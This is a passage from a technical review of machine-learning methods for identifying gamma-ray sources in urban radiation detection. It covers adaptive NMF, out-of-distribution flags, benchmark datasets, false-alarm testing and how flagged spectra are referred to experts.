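Adaptation may not explain the whole improvement. Adaptive NMF searched windows of one to five seconds in parallel, and the paper lists no such windows for fixed NMF. If a source stays equally strong for four seconds, a four-second window gives twice the SNR of a one-second window. Fixed NMF needed an SNR only 31% higher for cobalt, so the longer windows could account for much of the difference. A fairer test would give both methods the same windows.

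The field tests used detectors in vehicles, with four sources at six distances. Adaptive NMF detected sources other than NORM from farther away than the other two methods did, even though the fixed model had trained on background representative of the test area. But the vehicles made only eight passes at each distance, so each pass accounted for 12.5 percentage points of a detection rate.

The evidence for fewer false alarms comes from two demonstrations. In the first, Jones and colleagues trained fixed and adaptive NMF on background from Washington, D.C., and ran them on data from rural New Mexico. Fixed NMF raised many false alarms throughout. Adaptive NMF also started with a high false-alarm rate, but the rate fell after its first refit. With a refit every ten minutes and a full one-hour buffer, at most a sixth of the spectra in that refit could have come from New Mexico, which suggests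 that a small share of new background is enough to reduce false alarms.

Sayre and colleagues solved a similar problem by hand when they added background from their Texas test site to the training data. That works when a team knows where it is going and can record the background there first. Adaptive NMF can start without such a recording, but operators have to expect unreliable alarms for the first several minutes.

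The second demonstration used a 25-hour record from a fixed detector in the Chicago network that included rain. Adaptive NMF learned the change in background and raised far fewer false alarms than fixed NMF. Jones and colleagues explain that a fixed model with no rain in its training data would probably keep raising alarms for hours after the rain stopped. Once Adaptive NMF has a suitable component, it can adjust that component's contribution every second, so it doesn't need to retrain whenever the rain gets heavier or lighter.

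A fixed model trained on data from rainy periods would be a stronger competitor. *Characterization of precipitation-induced radon progeny deposition events using a city-scale sensor network* (Das, Abgrall and colleagues, 2025) modeled dry and rainy periods separately over six months in Chicago. The final models used 80 hours of dry background and 40 hours of radon-rich background. Most rain events lasted two to five hours, so collecting those 40 hours would take roughly eight to 20 events.

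Even that did not cover a December storm that brought far more radon than expected from its rainfall, perhaps because the air had passed over uranium-rich ground in Wyoming. The rain model matched the spectrum well when the count rate peaked, but the fit worsened as the rate fell, causing unwanted radium-226 alarms. Das and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each of three types of weather, but warn that this would require much more data and delay the start of monitoring for an uncertain gain.

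### The price of ignoring natural sources

Adaptive NMF penalizes source templates, and the penalty grows with the square of a template's contribution to the fit. This makes the software less likely to report NORM, which explains part of the reduction in false alarms.

A simplified calculation shows why this mainly affects natural sources. Suppose the best fit assigns a counts to the source and gives an alarm metric of ℓ. If the penalty is λa² and counts towards the loss, the metric falls to about

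ℓ / (1 + 2λa²/ℓ)

The field tests used λ = 0.0005. A distinctive source might need only 25 counts to reach a metric of 20, which the penalty would lower to 19.4. A source that resembles the background might need 250 counts to reach 20, which the penalty would lower to 4.8. The second source would have to be about twice as strong to make up the loss.

The penalty helps explain why Adaptive NMF detected radium-226 less well than both other methods in the field tests. The training loop adds to the problem, because natural sources that raise no alarm enter the buffer and the next model learns them as background. Jones and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile in city searches, where NORM is often not a threat. The trade-off is less suitable for a team looking for lost radium, such as old medical sources or luminous instrument dials. Such a team can reduce the penalty or set it to zero,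 but will get more false alarms.

Natural sources are hard to detect even with a background model that never updates. In the July 2026 benchmark by Bachleda and colleagues, fixed NMF detected only 0.4% of simulated encounters with natural sources when the overall limit was one false alarm an hour. A convolutional network detected 9.7%, but it raised false NORM alarms about five times as often (0.43 an hour compared with 0.09). When the limit was tightened to one false alarm in eight hours, fixed NMF detected 30% of all sources and the network detected 16%. The benchmark did not include Adaptive NMF, and no 2026 study seems to have compared it with the newer networks.

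### When the background absorbs an unlisted source

An isotope outside Adaptive NMF's template library may resemble a listed one closely enough to trigger an alarm, but it will then be misidentified. Das and colleagues identify the source as the isotope with the largest alarm metric, but they point out that the metrics for different isotopes follow different distributions and are not directly comparable. The largest metric may therefore not belong to the best-supported isotope, even when the right one is in the library.

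The published results do not show how often either problem occurs. Jones and colleagues counted any alarm during an encounter as a detection, whatever isotope the software named. They also used the same source data to build both the template library and the encounters for the simulated tests, so those tests included no isotope missing from the library.

An unlisted isotope that resembles no template can cause a more lasting problem. Its spectra raise no alarm, so they enter the buffer used to refit the background model. The model may then learn their shape, and the residual that could have revealed the isotope would shrink with each refit.

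Testing the deviance that remains after fitting the best template would catch some of these spectra before they reached the buffer. But a harmless new background also leaves a large deviance, and excluding it would stop the software from adapting. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026) found the same conflict in radio-signal monitoring. A model that kept updating absorbed a persistent signal, while a frozen model became outdated as the background drifted.

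One way to ease the conflict is to store unexplained spectra separately and look for patterns among them. *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors* did this with seven months of data from one detector in Northern Virginia. Sorting by count rate, which needs no source library, picked out 11,070 anomalous spectra from about 6.16 million. The researchers then used NMF to learn nine new components from these spectra while holding the background components fixed. They matched the new components to technetium-99m, iodine-123, iodine-131, fluorine-18, caesium-137 and cobalt-60, although only about 17 of the spectra probably contained cobalt.

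Technetium-99m accounted for several of the nine components because its spectrum varied with the material around it. Jones and colleagues suggest adding components learned in this way to Adaptive NMF's source library, so that a recurring source becomes a template instead of part of the background. Someone would still have to check each component before adding it, because one learned from misclassified rain would trigger a source alarm in every later storm.

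Developers could also keep the original background model running alongside the adaptive one. If a spectrum fits the adaptive model well but the original badly, the adaptive model has added a component since it started. An operator could then check whether rain or a change of location explains that component before letting it stay in the background model.

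## How should a flag be tested before it is used?

To measure how often a flag errs, a developer has to run it on three groups of spectra: background, sources in the classifier's training set, and sources outside it. Developers can count false alarms on background per hour because background is always present, but a rate per encounter is better for sources in the training set, which pass the detector only occasionally.

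### Where the unknown sources come from

The simplest test is to remove one isotope from training and treat its spectra as unknown, as Rädle and colleagues did with GAMMA_FLOW. Repeating this for every isotope on the list takes only computing time. The isotope has to stay out of every stage of development, though, because the test becomes too easy if the developer uses it to choose the network's settings or the cutoff.

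Measured spectra from sources left out of the model's training, such as Sandia's bismuth-207 and caesium-137, add the quirks of a real detector. Source injection combines such spectra with realistic surroundings. The software scales a source's spectrum to the strength the detector would record at each moment of a pass, draws Poisson counts from it and adds them to a background recording (Bandstra, Britt and colleagues, 2024, *Metrics and Methods for Radiation Detection Algorithm Characterization for Nuclear/Radiological Source Search*). The report gives the joint recommendations of eight US Department of Energy laboratories and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

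Simulated encounters also model the street. They supply thousands of passes with known answers, but any error in the simulation affects training and test data alike, so the test cannot reveal it.

Field trials include what simulations leave out, but they rarely include enough passes to measure a detection rate precisely. Jones and colleagues made eight passes at each distance. Under the Wilson confidence intervals that Bandstra and colleagues recommend for detection rates, even eight detections in eight passes are compatible with a true rate as low as 68%. Real background can also contain unknown sources, such as a passing nuclear-medicine patient, so some apparent false alarms may be genuine detections.

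### The choice of unknown decides the result

Van Omen and Morrow's flag worked far better on bismuth and caesium than on natural sources. The same pattern appears in ordinary source detection. The table shows the share of simulated encounters that NMF and a convolutional network each detected in tests by Bachleda and colleagues, with each method limited to one false alarm an hour.

| Source category | NMF | Convolutional network |
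|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 62.8% | 46.6% |
| Medical | 36.9% | 37.6% |
| Natural | 0.4% | 9.7% |

NMF would do better in a test with only industrial sources, but the network would do better if the test had only natural sources. The natural-source percentages are consistent with 228 encounters, of which NMF detected one and the network 22. The 95% Wilson intervals are 0.1% to 2.4% for NMF and 6.5% to 14.2% for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

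The difficulty of the test also depends on which other isotopes are on the classifier's list. Fluorine-18 and germanium-68 both emit positrons and have a strong line at 511 keV, so Bandstra and colleagues expect software to confuse them. If a developer removes fluorine-18 but leaves germanium-68 on the list, the germanium template will fit most of the fluorine spectrum and the flag will probably miss it. If neither is on the list, fluorine-18 is easy to flag as unknown.

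A useful test needs at least one unknown source with an isolated peak, one with a peak close to a listed isotope's, and one that resembles background. Developers should report the results for each type separately, along with the number of counts from the unknown source, because an average depends mainly on how many of each type they included.

### Oak Ridge's simulated street

Two public datasets provide simulated encounters. *Data for training and testing radiation detection algorithms in an urban environment* (Ghawaly, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020) describes the older one, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for a public programming competition. In the simulation, a 2 × 4 × 16 inch sodium iodide detector moves at constant speed along a street modelled on Knoxville, Tennessee. The simulation rearranges seven city blocks and varies the natural radioactivity of their materials. The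 dataset includes six source types, among them cobalt-60, technetium-99m and iodine-131.

The files record the time and energy of every detected gamma ray, so developers can build spectra over any time interval. The training set has about 4,900 runs with background alone and 4,800 with a source, and the answers give the source type and the time of closest approach.

The simulated street has no parked cars, pedestrians or other traffic, and the detector never stops. The simulation also leaves out rain and cosmic rays, so it cannot be used to test whether a flag would react to them. It has only six source types, so a leave-one-out test leaves the classifier just five to train on.

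The answers do not identify which counts came from the source, which makes it hard to report misses by source strength. To calculate signal-to-noise ratios, Bandstra and colleagues had to estimate the background from the seconds before each encounter, and they got negative values for 300 encounters.

### RADAI

*RADAI* (Ghawaly, Archer and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. It uses the same size of detector but has ten types of city block, including a bridge, a park and a tunnel. The detector speeds up, slows down and stops at traffic lights. Cosmic rays are present throughout, and about one run in ten includes rain based on 30 events measured at Oak Ridge. There are 300 training runs and 300 test runs, each an hour long, with 24 types of source.

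In the training runs, every detected gamma ray has a label giving its origin, so a developer can remove an isotope from training and then find exactly how many counts from that isotope were in each spectrum the flag missed. The answers for the test runs are not public, and an online service scores the results.

The test set deliberately goes beyond the training set. It includes city blocks and weaker signals that are missing from training, a higher top speed, and building materials whose natural radioactivity is 20% higher on average.

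It also has two unlisted isotopes, copper-67 and lutetium-177, which appear in no training run. Four others, including cobalt-60 and barium-133, appear in the training runs, but without some of the variants in the test set. Detecting those variants tests how well a method handles altered spectra of known isotopes, so only copper-67 and lutetium-177 test it on isotopes missing from training.

A system gets no credit in RADAI's online scoring for recognizing that an isotope is unfamiliar. Berkeley Data Cloud's *Source Lists for RADAI Datasets* gives 24 names for that scoring, and "unknown" is not among them. A developer would do better to test an out-of-distribution flag by removing isotopes from the labelled training runs and scoring the results independently.

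Developers also cannot use RADAI on its own to test how a flag responds to a faulty or drifting detector. Berkeley Data Cloud's *RADAI interactive datasets* lists one detector type with no energy drift or dead time. Developers can add some of the missing variation. Bandstra and colleagues suggest energy shifts of 5% to 10% at 661 keV and changes of up to 15% in resolution for typical crystal scintillators. Since the files record each gamma ray's energy, multiplying every energy by 1.05 simulates a 5% shift.

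A flag that performs well on RADAI still needs a test on measured spectra, because simulated spectra differ from measured ones. Ghawaly and colleagues had to multiply the simulated cosmic-ray contribution by about 2.2 to match measurements from a detector on a laboratory roof.

### Image-style networks on RADAI

Bachleda and colleagues used RADAI to test networks designed for images. They stacked consecutive spectra, typically six of one second each, into a "waterfall" with energy along one axis and time along the other. The convolutional network treats the time steps much as an image network treats the red, green and blue channels of a photograph, so it can learn how a source's spectrum rises and fades as the detector passes.

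The window advances one spectrum at a time, so an hour-long run gives about 3,595 overlapping waterfalls, and neighbouring ones are nearly identical. Dividing them at random between training and validation would put near-copies of training examples in the validation set and inflate the network's score. Bachleda and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole runs to one set or the other.

A single source can trigger alarms in many overlapping windows, so the software groups alarms less than 20 seconds apart and keeps the one with the highest confidence in each group. The table compares the convolutional network with NMF across all sources.

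| False-alarm limit | Network detected | NMF detected | Network identified | NMF identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per hour | 43.3% | 41.5% | 29.5% | 26.3% |
| One per 4 hours | 21.0% | 33.5% | 17.4% | 22.3% |
| One per 8 hours | 16.2% | 29.8% | 13.9% | 20.3% |

These are shares of all encounters. The paper defines the identification rate as the detection rate times the classification rate, but its figures don't follow this formula.

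The absolute detection rates are a poor guide to performance on a real street, because the dataset's designers adjusted the source strengths so that baseline methods would detect about half the sources at one false alarm in eight hours. The comparison between methods is more informative, and their ranking reverses under a stricter false-alarm limit.

The network has an output for each of the 24 source types, but the training runs contain no examples of copper-67 or lutetium-177. Bachleda and colleagues report results by category, so the paper does not show how the network labeled these two isotopes or with what confidence.

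### Area under the curve and the operating point

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff changes. The area under the curve (AUROC) averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate, including rates no operator would accept. Bandstra and colleagues therefore advise against using AUROC to judge detection and recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

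Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar spectra follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.99. The averages are 3.29 standard deviations apart, and a cutoff that flags 1% of familiar spectra misses 17% of unfamiliar ones. Limiting false alarms to one in eight hours, at one spectrum per second, requires a cutoff 3.98 standard deviations above the familiar average, which misses 75% of unfamiliar spectra.

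A ROC curve also doesn't show whether the developer chose the right threshold. Jones and colleagues drew theirs by varying the threshold and measuring the detection and false-alarm rates on the same data, which shows what a method can achieve with a suitable threshold. Before deployment, the developer still has to fix the threshold and measure the false-alarm rate on new background spectra.

### Scoring spectra or encounters

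*Synthetic urban gamma-ray spectra for training spectral detection and identification models* is a RADAI dataset of individual spectra, so it suits tests of how a flag responds to one spectrum at a time. But an operator cares whether the system detects a source at any point during a pass.

Scoring by spectrum can understate or overstate the share of encounters a flag catches. If a source stays in view for five spectra and the flag has an independent 30% chance of catching each, it catches 83% of encounters. A method that flags all 100 spectra from one slow pass and none of the five spectra from each of nine fast passes catches 69% of spectra but only 10% of encounters.

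Bandstra and colleagues count an encounter as detected if the alarm falls within a set interval around the closest approach. Several alarms in that interval count once, and alarms outside it count as false. Sayre and colleagues used an interval of 30 seconds in their comparison with ARAD, while Bachleda and colleagues describe one that extends 80 seconds on either side of the closest approach. Because the length of the interval affects the result, detection rates from the two studies would not be comparable even if the sources and false-alarm limits were the same.

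A test should record how long the operator has a wrong answer before the out-of-distribution flag appears. If the classifier wrongly names caesium-137 in the first second and the flag appears in the fifth, the encounter counts as a success even though the operator has had a wrong answer for four seconds.

### How much background does a test need?

If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the developer needs a test so long that a system at that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

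exp(−rT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/r

For one false alarm in eight hours, r is 0.125 per hour and T is 24 hours. According to Bandstra and colleagues, some large operations need rates as low as one a week. Testing for that rate would take 21 days without a false alarm.

Even a system that averages one false alarm every 16 hours, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the 24-hour test, which allows none. The developer can instead plan a longer test that gives the same confidence but allows at most one false alarm in 38 hours, or at most two in 50 hours. At the permitted rate, RADAI's 300 test hours would contain about 37 false alarms, enough to measure the rate to within about 16%.

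The calculation assumes a constant rate, but rain changes the rate. Bandstra and colleagues found that Knoxville has rain on about 35% of days, so a randomly chosen day of recording would probably be dry, and a dry day cannot be used to verify the false-alarm rate in wet weather.

By the same arithmetic, the number of spectra in a dataset limits how strict a cutoff it can support. Van Omen and Morrow's groups of about 6,667 spectra were large enough to set cutoffs for a 1% false-alarm rate. At one false alarm in eight hours, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per spectrum, a group would contain 0.23 false alarms on average and would have a 79% chance of containing none. Even if the developer sets the cutoff at the highest score in the group, the expected false-alarm rate is about one in 6,668 spectra, more than four times the limit.

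Verifying the stricter rate takes about 86,000 independent spectra with no false alarm, which is again 24 hours of data at one spectrum per second. To show that fewer than 1% of encounters with familiar sources raise a flag, a developer needs a separate test of about 300 such encounters with no flag.

### What instrument standards test

IEEE's *American National Standard Performance Criteria for Handheld Instruments* (2021), known as N42.34, is the active US standard for handheld devices that identify isotopes. Lorier (2014), in *Validation of ANSI N42.34*, describes a test in an earlier draft of the standard. The draft required less than one alarm an hour in a stable background and allowed up to two alarms in a five-hour test. The figures in the current edition may differ.

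A five-hour test is too short to verify the false-alarm rates that search teams want. An instrument that averages one false alarm every two hours, four times the rate of one every eight hours, would pass about 54% of the time.

The draft also required the display to indicate when the instrument could not identify an isotope. The model that Lorier tested showed "Unk", for unknown, when the isotope was not in its library. As Lorier describes it, this requirement did not limit how often the instrument could misidentify an unlisted isotope as one in its library.

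Another test checked for false identifications on background alone. To pass, the instrument had to name no isotope, or indicate that identification was impossible, in nine of ten trials. Lorier's instrument showed "Unknown" every time, and he could not tell whether that counted as a pass. For an out-of-distribution flag, it should count as a failure, because an operator who sees "unknown" on plain background will learn to ignore the flag.

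Other standards set different limits, such as the one to two false alarms an hour that Bandstra and colleagues cite for backpack detectors. Sayre and colleagues note that US Department of Homeland Security standards mainly cover fixed sites such as vehicle portals, so many do not apply directly to mobile systems. In an earlier edition of N42.34, IEEE (2015) warned that passing the tests did not show that an instrument could identify every isotope in every environment. Bandstra and colleagues describe the American standards as minimum requirements that leave out the hardest current scenarios.

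### Testing again after a change

A new detector of the same model can change the false-alarm rate, because resolution and efficiency vary between units. Age, humidity and temperature also change each unit. Automatic calibration corrects the energy scale. Jones and colleagues tested their method on a sodium iodide detector between −40°C and +50°C, and the peak at 1,460 keV moved by less than 0.2%. However, a peak that has become wider still needs a new template. A short check with calibration sources can show whether the templates still fit before the longer background test begins.

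Testing a flag for use at a new site requires background spectra measured there. Bandstra and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each of about 165,000 spectra from roads on the US East and West coasts with the average of them all. The scores from the two coasts had clearly different distributions, so a cutoff set on one coast would produce a different false-alarm rate on the other.

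After a software change, the developer can replay old recordings, provided the system saved the time and energy of each gamma ray. If the change adds an isotope to the list, the developer should repeat all the tests with unknown sources, because the new template may fit an unlisted isotope that the flag used to catch. Adaptive software updates its background model every few minutes, so the replay should include those updates and present the same unlisted source early and late in the recording to check whether the model has begun to treat it as background.

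## What should the system do with the classifier's answer when a spectrum is flagged?

A flag means that the classifier's answer may not apply to the spectrum. Van Omen and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust the analysis of a flagged measurement, whether a new source or new proportions of known sources caused the flag. A flag doesn't show whether a source is present, so the response also depends on the source alarm, which should come from a test that doesn't use the classifier's label.

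| | Source alarm | No source alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | Withhold the label, report an unidentified source and investigate | Withhold the label, measure again, and check the detector and background |
| **No flag** | Show the label as provisional and follow the usual alarm procedure | Take no action, but keep the spectrum |

A flag without an alarm often comes from a new background or a drifting detector, so one such flag does not justify stopping anyone. If these flags persist, the operator should treat the classifier as unreliable until someone finds the cause.

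At one spectrum per second, the flag can switch on and off during a single pass. If the label returned each time the flag cleared, the operator would see an answer that the system had just withdrawn. A safer design withholds the label for the whole encounter after one flag, but this raises the false-alarm rate per encounter. With ten independent spectra per encounter and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, 9.6% of encounters with familiar sources would lose their label. Keeping the rate at 1% per encounter requires a rate of about 0.1% per spectrum.

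### When the top label is harmless

A flag means the classifier's label may be wrong, so a harmless top label, such as technetium-99m or rain, is not a reason to dismiss the flag. Mistakes are most likely with these labels because medical patients and rain cause many alarms, which makes the labels easy to accept.

In *An analysis of gamma-ray data collected at traffic intersections in Northern Virginia*, Hoteling, Moore and colleagues (2021) trained a group of classifiers on a month of alarms from the 19-detector array described earlier, then had known sources driven past some of the detectors. The training month contained no cobalt-60, and the software mislabelled cobalt-60 every time, usually as "rain".

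That software had no out-of-distribution flag. If it had included one, a rule that let "rain" cancel the flag would have discarded the warning for most of the cobalt passes. A rule that trusted medical labels would be worse still, because the flag would then have no effect on the most common label, technetium-99m, which alone accounted for about 60% of the anomalies that analysts labelled in the first month.

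A harmless label on a flagged spectrum is still weak evidence that the source is harmless. Many flagged spectra probably come from familiar sources in unfamiliar conditions, and the label is often right for those, so an officer can use it to decide what to check. If the label is technetium-99m, the officer can look for the 140 keV peak and take a longer measurement to see whether the mismatch disappears. If these checks support the label, the officer can clear the case on the new evidence.

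### Why an unflagged label can still be wrong

A spectrum can fit the known templates well and still get a wrong answer, such as the extra isotope in Van Omen and Morrow's barium-133 results. Unlisted isotopes can also go unflagged if they are weak or resemble a mixture of listed ones.

Better scoring cannot remove all these misses. Li and colleagues trained a test on image features from both familiar and unfamiliar classes, which gave it information that a test in real use would not have. It still could not fully separate the two groups in the harder datasets.

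High confidence is less reassuring than it seems. Hoteling and colleagues' software gave 55% of its labels a probability of 1.00, but they had not calibrated these probabilities. An unlisted isotope that closely resembles a listed one can also produce both high confidence and a small residual, so both checks can miss it. An unflagged alarm should therefore go through the same checks as it would in a system without a flag.

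### Chow's rule

Abstention avoids errors but costs time, so the system needs a rule for when to use it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) credits C. K. Chow with the optimal rule. Let p be the probability that the top label is correct, and suppose a correct answer costs nothing. The classifier should answer only if

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of referral

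which is the same as

p > 1 − (cost of referral / cost of an error)

The table works this out for two cost ratios and a label with a 95% probability of being correct.

| Cost of an error | Minimum p for an answer | Expected cost of answering at p = 0.95 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 referrals | 0.8 | 0.25 referrals | Answer |
| 1,000 referrals | 0.999 | 50 referrals | Refer |

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the cutoff, not its exact value. With a cutoff of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A cutoff of 0.999 is much harder to verify, because that takes about 3,000 test spectra without an error.

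Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose a spectrum has a 97% chance of being technetium-99m and a 3% chance of being a lost caesium-137 source. If clearing the lost source is as bad as making 1,000 referrals, answering "technetium" is on average 30 times as bad as referring the spectrum, although the label is very probably right. The penalty for referral can vary too, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows a different penalty for each case.

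### Why the rule needs a separate flag

According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when its probability estimates contain significant errors.

Developers can reduce these errors for listed isotopes. When Lalor and colleagues adapted their network with unlabelled measurements, the gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from about 22 percentage points to 4 on lanthanum bromide detectors and 6 on sodium iodide detectors.

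Unlisted isotopes cause a different error. The classifier divides all the probability among the isotopes on its list, so if u is the true probability that the source is unlisted,

reported probability = true probability / (1 − u)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the source is unlisted and a 39.6% chance that it is caesium-137. Even a perfectly trained classifier would report 0.396/0.4, or 99%, for caesium, because it considers only listed sources. If an error is as bad as five referrals, Chow's rule would accept the answer because the expected loss appears to be 0.05 referrals, when it is actually about three.

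Ordinary recalibration adjusts reported probabilities using examples of listed classes, so it does not give a value for u. In image recognition, Lyu and Gutierrez (*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, 2022) found that standard calibration methods were much less effective when the test included classes absent from training.

Changing the confidence cutoff does not solve the problem either. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some cases every fixed cutoff leads to different decisions from the best rule. In the paper's example, all the known classes are equally probable, so the classifier's output is the same whether an unknown class is very likely or very unlikely.

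The best rule adds a second term. It refers a spectrum when

(1 − a − b)(1 − p) + bR > a

Here p is the classifier's probability for the top label, assuming the source is on the list. R is how likely the spectrum is among unfamiliar spectra, divided by how likely it is among familiar ones. The weight a reflects the penalty for referring a familiar spectrum, and b the penalty for answering an unfamiliar one. Both weights also depend on how common unfamiliar spectra are.

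With a = 0.05, b = 0.15 and p = 0.99, the first term is only 0.008, but the rule still refers the spectrum if R is above 0.28. If b is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule, which would accept the same answer for any R.

Nobody can calculate R exactly, because it depends on sources that the developer has not anticipated. Narasimhan and colleagues' method for this situation replaces R with an existing out-of-distribution score. For gamma spectra, that score could be the deviance or reconstruction error. A simpler system could answer only when the spectrum is unflagged and p is above Chow's cutoff. This loses some efficiency because a very good fit cannot make up for slightly low confidence, but developers can test the two cutoffs separately.

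### Sandia's prioritization matrix

Van Omen and Morrow suggest combining the flag with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in a prioritization matrix. The matrix divides SNR into low and high, but users can add more levels, which mostly reflect concerns about radiation dose. Certain combinations generate an alarm, meaning a spectroscopist should investigate. If the spectrum is unflagged, the estimated proportions are a first estimate of its composition. Whether those proportions are worrying depends on the application, and users may first have to convert them into source activities.

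SNR also helps with interpreting the flag. As SNR rises, the detector misses fewer out-of-distribution spectra, while the cutoff keeps the false-alarm rate about the same. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct on a strong signal than on a weak one, and the absence of a flag on a weak signal is little evidence that the spectrum is in-distribution.

They recommend the method as a supplementary tool for the initial screening of large batches of spectra, and do not propose it for live control of a checkpoint. The software is fast enough for live use, but a false flag at a checkpoint can hold up a vehicle, whereas one in a batch takes some of an analyst's reading time. A live system would also need a cutoff set for its shorter spectra.

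### How many flags are true?

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass a checkpoint and one carries an unfamiliar source. The system flags 1% of the other vehicles and catches 90% of unfamiliar sources.

1. The expected number of true flags is 0.9.
2. The expected number of false flags is 1% of 9,999, or about 100.
3. The share of flags that are true is 0.9/100.9, or about 0.9%.

Catching every unfamiliar source would raise the share of flagged vehicles that carry one from 0.9% to only 1%. Reducing the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. Even at 0.9%, a flagged vehicle is about 90 times as likely to carry an unfamiliar source as a vehicle chosen at random.

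Laboratory tests like the one Rädle and colleagues used to choose a cutoff can hide this problem. If half the test spectra were unknown, 99% of the flags in this example would be correct. Developers should therefore recalculate this percentage for the mix of sources they expect in the field.

The system can use source alarms to help decide which flags deserve attention. Hoteling and colleagues recorded 48,974 anomalies in 168,336 detector-hours, or about seven per detector per day. If the system checked one spectrum per anomaly and falsely flagged 1% of them, each detector would produce about one false flag every two weeks. If it checked every one-second spectrum with the same error rate, each detector would produce 864 false flags a day. The real rate during alarms could be higher than 1%, because passing sources vary more than simulated ones. Even so, the difference is large enough to justify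 responding automatically to most flags raised without an alarm.

### Measure again or refer?

At US ports, a vehicle that sets off a radiation portal alarm already gets a second measurement. It goes to a secondary inspection area, where an officer uses a handheld detector to identify the source, according to HSToday's report on a review by the Government Accountability Office. Even harmless alarms take up officers' time and keep truck drivers waiting, Marine Link reports. A newer type of portal was partly intended to shorten these inspections, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011).

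A flagged spectrum leaves three main choices. The delays in the table are rough guides.

| Response | Delay | Main cost | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure longer | Seconds to minutes | The vehicle or person waits | Weak signals and chance flags |
| Use a better detector | Minutes | An officer and another instrument | Overlapping peaks or a faulty first detector |
| Refer to a specialist | Minutes to hours | Expert time | Unlisted isotopes and unexplained shapes |

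Measuring longer is usually the easiest first step because extra counts reduce chance errors. A mismatch caused by noise should then fade, so one that grows has another cause, which could be either an unlisted isotope or an inaccurate template.

A higher-resolution detector also provides a check on the first instrument. About 40% of the anomalies in Hoteling and colleagues' first month came from an instrument error, recognizable by a sudden drop in the count rate. Software can check for such faults before anyone calls a specialist.

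The earlier example shows when a second measurement is worthwhile. Suppose each referral costs one unit and each second measurement costs 0.05. Referring all 101 flagged vehicles costs 101 units. Measuring them all again first leaves about one false flag and 0.81 true ones, if the second measurement has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first. The total cost then falls to about seven units.

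But the second measurement also clears 0.09 of the true cases. The saving of 94 units justifies this only if missing a source is less than about 1,000 times as bad as a referral. A longer measurement that catches 99% of the remaining true cases raises that limit to about 10,000 times.

The assumption of independence is optimistic. If half the false flags come from a lasting cause, such as calibration drift, about 50 vehicles will be flagged again however often the operator repeats the measurement. Those cases need a different detector or a specialist.

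## How do operators and remote experts handle flagged spectra?

Border agencies already have a procedure for alarms that the first instrument cannot explain, and a flagged spectrum can go through the same steps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes them in *Expert Support in the Assessment of Alarms and Alerts*, a draft that it circulated to governments for comment. IAEA's final version came out at the end of 2025. The draft has five stages:

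1. An instrument, such as a portal that vehicles drive through, raises an alarm.
2. A front-line officer repeats the measurement with the same instrument or another one. If the second measurement shows nothing, the alarm was probably false.
3. The officer checks whether the radiation is strong enough to be a hazard.
4. The officer identifies the isotope and collects other evidence, such as shipping documents and answers to questions.
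5. The officer releases the vehicle or person, or detains them for further investigation.

If the officer cannot settle the case, an expert joins and the two decide together. *Implementing nuclear security detection architecture at borders*, in WCO News, describes much the same sequence at Cuban customs. Officers who cannot explain a container's alarm block the container and examine it with a handheld identifier. If that does not settle it, they call in experts. The officers never themselves open a container that carries a radiation risk.

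### What the remote expert needs

Experts can work at the checkpoint, travel to it or advise from elsewhere, a service that some countries call technical reachback. The US Coast Guard, for example, sends data from its handheld detectors to scientists at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), a review by Congress's auditor, reports that a new transmission system made sending this data more secure.

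The IAEA recommends that experts analyse the measurements independently. An officer who cannot transmit the data can send a photograph of the instrument's screen, but the assessment is incomplete until someone examines the spectrum. The spectrum matters even more in a flagged case, because the screen may show only an isotope name, and the flag means that name may be wrong. The officer should send the full spectrum with background recorded before and after the alarm.

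A longer measurement also helps the expert. Mobile detectors typically record a spectrum every one to four seconds, but the IAEA prefers a measurement of several minutes when the person or object is not moving. At a constant count rate, extending the measurement from two seconds to five minutes reduces the relative noise by a factor of about 12.

The IAEA considers it best for experts or an automated system, which may use artificial intelligence, to access the data in real time and analyze it immediately. It still wants experts available to validate automated results and support the final decision. It also suggests that an automated system can repeat the analysis with different algorithms and notify an expert if necessary. A program that reanalyzes a flagged spectrum should preferably use a different template library from the first program, since two programs with the same library can make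 the same mistake about an isotope missing from it.

### How many alarms are harmless?

The IAEA sorts alarms into three types once the cause is known. A false alarm involves no radioactive material. An innocent alarm comes from material that is under regulatory control or exempt from it, such as a licensed shipment, a medical patient or a load of ceramic tiles. A non-innocent alarm comes from material outside regulatory control, such as a lost source.

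Nearly all cargo alarms are innocent. IAEA's *Improved Assessment of Initial Alarms from Radiation Detection Instruments*, which describes a research project completed in November 2020, reports more than 10,000 portal monitors worldwide and hundreds of thousands of alarms a year, over 99% of them caused by natural materials. In the United States, GAO found in 2016 that harmless goods set off hundreds of thousands of alarms a year, with more than 20 million cargo containers and 100 million vehicles passing through the ports. Fewer than 1% of those containers and vehicles therefore set off such an alarm, but each alarm required a second scan.

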